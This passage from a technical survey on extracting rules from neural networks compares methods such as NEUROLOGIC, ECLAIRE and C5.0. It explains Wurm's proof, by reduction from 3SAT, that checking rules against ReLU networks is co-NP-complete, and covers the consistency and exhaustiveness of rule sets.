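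*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) compares its method with ECLAIRE, C5.0 and CGXPLAIN on four small tasks. NEUROLOGIC produced the fewest and shortest rules. C5.0 took only 0.1 seconds on the XOR task but missed the pattern, as it had in the ECLAIRE tests.

### Why the three families rarely meet

All the methods in these comparisons produce propositional rules. Vilone and Longo included only methods that do not use the network's internals, that describe the whole network, and that produce if-then rules. The first condition alone excludes most fuzzy and region-based methods.

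Finding one network that suits all three families is also hard, because the exact methods need different activation functions. Training a separate network for each method makes the results hard to interpret, because the network affects the score as much as the method does. In the comparison of Bern2Edge with ECLAIRE, for example, Gamal El-Din and colleagues attribute Bern2Edge's short rule lists mainly to the activation curves of its special network. Even when they trained that network without a teacher, the method produced only 24 to 46 rules.

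The usual measures don't suit all three families equally well. An exact method has 100% fidelity by design, so only the size of its description is worth comparing. A box proved correct never disagrees with the network, but it may cover only a small part of the input space. A fuzzy rule with ten conditions joined by the interactive-or is not comparable to one short yes/no rule.

A limited comparison of TREPAN, REX, the interactive-or and validity interval analysis should still be possible on a sigmoid network with one hidden layer and a few numerical inputs, which would suit all four. Researchers could measure fidelity on real data and on points spread evenly over the input space. The Iris study by Palade, Neagu and Patton came close to this comparison, but it covered only interval and fuzzy rules.

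### Why proving a rule is hard

Wurm contributed an analysis of how computationally hard it is to decide whether a given rule holds for a given network. Validity interval analysis had already been used to verify extracted rules in the 1990s, although Wurm writes that he knows of no earlier attempt.

Checking rules against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules, and also for monotonicity rules, which describe how the output changes when the inputs change.

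A single counterexample, an input that satisfies the antecedent but not the consequent, shows that a rule is false. Finding a counterexample may take a long time, but checking one is quick. The class co-NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "no" has a short proof, such as a counterexample, that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is co-NP-complete if it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any co-NP-complete problem, and most experts believe that none exists.

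For a ReLU network, the short proof can state which units are on and which linear conditions in the rule hold. The network is linear within that pattern, so a computer can quickly decide whether a matching input exists. The proof doesn't have to include the input itself, which could have infinitely many decimal places.

A propositional rule is a special case of an oblique rule, and an oblique rule is an M-of-N rule with only one condition. Wurm can therefore cover all three by showing that checking M-of-N rules is in co-NP and that checking propositional rules is at least as hard as any problem in co-NP. For monotonicity rules, which compare two inputs, he places two copies of the network side by side and checks an oblique rule about the pair.

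### Turning a logic puzzle into a rule

To show that propositional rules are hard to check, Wurm starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses that each join three conditions with "or", such as

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Here a = true, b = false and c = false works. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

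Wurm turns the formula into a ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The construction uses a ramp function r(z), which is 0 below 0, equals z between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 above that. A few ReLU units can compute it. The network then works in three steps:

1. For each variable x, calculate r(2x − 1) for "x is true" and r(1 − 2x) for "x is false". At most one of these is above 0.
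2. For each clause, add up the values of its three conditions and apply r. The result is 1 if any condition is fully true, and 0 if all three are 0.
3. Add up the results for all q clauses, subtract q − 1, and replace a negative total with 0.

In the example, q is 2. For a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, both clauses give 1 and the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the first clause gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is 0.

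The output reaches 1 only if every clause gives 1, which means that the formula has a solution. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast program for checking rules would thus also be a fast program for 3SAT.

This rule's antecedent is a box and its consequent is a limit on one number, so the difficulty comes from the network rather than the rule.

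### Fuzzy rules as monotonicity statements

A fuzzy rule holds to a degree, so it can't be tested as simply true or false. Wurm replaces fuzzy rules with statements about how the output changes. For example, "If x₁ is big and x₂ is small, then the output is big" becomes "if x₁ rises or stays the same and x₂ falls or stays the same, then the output doesn't fall".

This replacement loses much of the original meaning. For example, a unit that computes sigmoid(4(x₁ + x₂ − 2)), with both inputs between 0 and 1, satisfies the monotonicity version of "if x₁ is high and x₂ is high, then yes" because its output never falls when the inputs rise. But the output never exceeds 0.5, so the unit never outputs "yes". A statement about steadily rising outputs also can't express a rule with a term such as "medium", like "if petal length is medium, then Versicolor". Wurm's result therefore doesn't show how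 hard it is to check fuzzy rules that have membership functions.

### Consistency and exhaustiveness

Wurm also defines two properties of a rule set that don't depend on a particular network. He calls the set consistent if at least one network could satisfy all the rules. (The 1995 taxonomy uses "consistency" differently, to compare training sessions.) He calls the set exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input.

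Suppose a network has one input, x, and one numerical output. Together, the rules "if x ≤ 0, then the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, then the output is 0" are consistent and exhaustive. Without the second rule, the set is consistent but not exhaustive, because no rule restricts the output when x is above 0. If we instead replace the second rule with "if x is between −1 and 1, then the output is 1", the set is inconsistent, because the output would have to be both 0 and 1 at x = 0.

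Wurm proves that both questions are co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem in co-NP. He doesn't prove that they belong to co-NP, so they could be harder. For monotonicity rules alone, the answers are trivial. These rules are always consistent, because a network with constant output obeys all of them, and never exhaustive, because that output can be any number.

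He also proves that if a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules is consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network must compute a constant. When the output varies, different networks can satisfy the same rules. For example, if one network's output rises with x and satisfies the rule "if x is between 0.2 and 0.3, then the output is between 0.2 and 0.3", another network's output could rise slightly faster at first and slightly slower later and still satisfy it. Adding rules with narrower ranges reduces the possible differences between the networks, but a finite number of rules can't eliminate them.

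The theorem concerns only exact numerical outputs, and a finite set of rules can still determine the class everywhere. It also assumes that each consequent refers only to the output. EC-DT's consequents depend on the input, as in "the output is x₁ − x₂ − 0.5", so a finite list of them can describe a ReLU network exactly.

### Hard in general, possible in many cases

Rules are hard to find as well as to check. According to Zhou, Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning rules directly from data. Training a network first therefore doesn't make finding rules easy in general.

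These results describe the worst case, and many individual rules are easy to prove. One example is the rule "if x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ ≤ 0.2, then yes" for the ReLU XOR network from the section on regions. No unit switches on or off inside the box defined by the rule, so the output is x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 throughout. Its lowest value there is 0.1, which proves the rule.

Programs that verify ReLU networks use the same idea. They first calculate limits for each unit to find which ones can't switch inside the box. Then they branch on the remaining units, treating each as on in one branch and off in the other, and stop exploring a branch once its limits are enough to determine the answer. If 20 units can switch, there are at most about a million patterns to check, and usually far fewer, but with 100 there may be too many even for a fast program.

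Most of this verification work concerns very small boxes, such as slight changes to one image, in which few units switch. Extracted rules are harder to verify because a useful rule covers a large part of the input space. A program may then run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.
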